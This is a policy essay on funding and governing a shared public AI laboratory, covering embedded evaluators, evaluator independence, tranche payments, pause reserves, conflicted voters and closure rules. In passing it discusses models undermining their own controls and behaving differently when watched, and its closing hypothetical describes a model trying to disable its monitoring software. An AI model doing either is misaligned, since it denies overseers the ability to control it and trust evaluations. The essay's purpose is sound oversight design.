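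OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

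Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

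Apollo's publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks that Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, resembles contract work.

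Payment can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own its shares, but an evaluator that hopes for more consulting work has a similar reason to be lenient.

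Good evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with more than 400 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

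The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. Even so, a shared laboratory could copy all three changes cheaply.

### When the next payment depends on a test

Backers can pay in tranches, which are instalments that each depend on a stated condition. A backer that pays €300 million every four months has much more influence than one that pays all €900 million in January. But if the laboratory can't pay its staff unless it meets the condition, its managers will look for an easy test or a lenient judge.

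Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one evaluator's test by mistake. If the laboratory can go to three evaluators and report only the best result, the chance rises to 49 per cent, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. With five evaluators, it is 67 per cent. The laboratory should therefore have to register each test before it starts and publish every result.

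A test can also be too small to rule out rare failures. If a model completes 300 tasks without a dangerous action, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A laboratory short of money would prefer the smaller test, and might also train its model on similar tasks. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model can behave differently when it is aware of being evaluated, so a perfect score may be misleading.

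After a failed test, the backers could change what the laboratory may spend its money on instead of withdrawing the money. The safety team would receive its full budget whatever the result, and only the money for more capable models would depend on passing. The managers would still want to pass, but they would not have to dismiss anyone if they failed. The backers should not get the withheld money back, since a finance ministry with a tight budget might then welcome a failed test.

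### One set of terms

The table applies these ideas to the laboratory that spends €2 billion a year. Its safety board has seven experts who serve single terms and own no shares in AI companies.

| Term | Who decides | What they measure | How the laboratory or a backer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% safety floor | Safety board | Spending and processor hours used each quarter | Relabelling product work |
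| €300 million reserve for pauses | Trustees of a separate account | Whether the board or members have ordered a stop | Calling a budget problem a safety problem |
| Three tranches of €300 million | Independent evaluator | Results of tests that the board chose a year earlier | Training on similar tasks |
| Choice of evaluator | A draw from a list that the members approve | Income from the laboratory, its backers and its rivals | Promising a contract for later |
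| No votes for conflicted backers | Outside tribunal | Sales to the laboratory and stakes in suppliers or rivals | Holding the stake through another company |
| Closure | Two thirds of members without a conflict | Copies of the weights and money left | Moving staff and models out beforehand |

The members pay €1.1 billion in January without conditions, with €600 million for safety and €500 million for administration, evaluators and the operation of existing models. They place the other €900 million, which is for more capable models, in a separate account at the start of the year. The laboratory receives €300 million from this account in each of January, May and September if it passes the evaluator's tests. If it fails, that payment stays in the account until it passes, and after six months the safety team may spend the money instead.

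The laboratory needs the reserve because it cannot cancel wages and machine leases immediately. If two thirds of each tranche goes on such costs, the laboratory would still owe €50 million a month after a stop, so €300 million would last six months. The founders would have to pay in the reserve before the first training run, on top of the yearly budget. Borrowing the money would add to the monthly bills and require a larger reserve.

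The evaluator receives a fixed €20 million a year, 1 per cent of the budget, from the members' account rather than from the laboratory. This would pay for about 40 people at the laboratory's average salary, compared with METR's six at Anthropic. The evaluator serves for three years and may not work for the laboratory or its backers for two years afterwards. It may publish its findings after 30 days, and the laboratory can remove only details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. A second evaluator repeats a random sample of the first one's tests.

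Few organisations could do this work today, and METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the list were too short, a draw would add little protection. The members might have to pay to train evaluators for several years before they had a real choice.

A backer with a conflict of interest loses its vote on releases, stops, the safety floor and the list of evaluators. Such backers include companies that sell to the laboratory or compete with it. For investment funds, the tribunal should look at how concentrated their holdings are. A fund that owns a little of every company has good reasons to be cautious and should not be excluded for owning some Nvidia shares, but a fund with a tenth of its assets in the laboratory's chip supplier has a conflict. The members should remove excluded votes from the total, and at least half of the member states must remain eligible to vote.

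The laboratory needs rules for closure in advance because, if it fails, its most valuable property may be a dangerous model. American nuclear operators must save to dismantle a reactor while it is still running. The laboratory's founders could likewise set aside €125 million, enough to pay all its staff for three months, so that people stay to guard the model's weights and hand over the research. Lenders should have no claim on the weights, because a court might otherwise sell the weights to the highest bidder.

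The members would then vote on whether to transfer each model to another public laboratory with equal security or destroy every copy. The laboratory would publish its safety findings, except those that would help an attacker. It would sell the machines and pay its staff and creditors, then give any unspent safety money to a research body named in the founding agreement. Other public money would return to the members in proportion to what they paid. Any transfer of weights would need the same two-thirds vote even when nobody was planning a closure, to stop managers from moving the models out before one.

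### A failed test while a rival is ahead

Suppose a rival company releases a stronger model in March. In late April the evaluator gives the shared laboratory's new model 3,000 tasks, and the model tries to switch off the software that monitors it in nine of them. The limit is one task in a thousand, so the model fails.

The managers want to release it anyway with extra monitoring. They argue that the rival probably tests less carefully and that customers will not wait. The safety board orders a 90-day stop, and the May tranche stays in the account. The cloud company that would run the model for customers also wants the model released, but it has no vote because it sells computing to the laboratory.

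The council has twelve member states. The tribunal excludes two of them from the vote, because one owns a data-centre company that would earn money from the release and the other's wealth fund has a large stake in the chip supplier. Ending the stop early requires two thirds of the remaining ten, or seven votes. Six vote to end it, so the stop continues. If the two excluded states had voted with the six, they would have had eight of twelve votes, exactly two thirds, and the model would have gone on sale.

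The researchers find the cause, but the repair takes longer than 90 days, so the board renews the stop. On 1 October the model passes a new set of 3,000 tasks from a second evaluator, and the May and September tranches, which total €600 million, become available. The laboratory first replaces the €250 million that the five-month stop took from the reserve, which leaves €350 million for more capable models. If there had been no reserve and a failure had meant forfeiting the tranches, the laboratory would have lost the whole €600 million, and its managers would have had a strong reason in May to look for a more lenient evaluator.

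These terms protect the laboratory's budget but not its position in the market. The laboratory is now five months further behind, and the rival may have been selling a model with the same fault during that time. The evaluator could reduce that danger by giving the rival the tasks that exposed the fault, though the rival would not have to use them.

The six states that voted to end the stop might also decline to pay the following year. The founders could require members to commit their contributions three years ahead, which would fund the laboratory through one such delay. But if most members joined mainly to overtake the rival, the six may not find it hard to win a seventh vote the next time a model fails.
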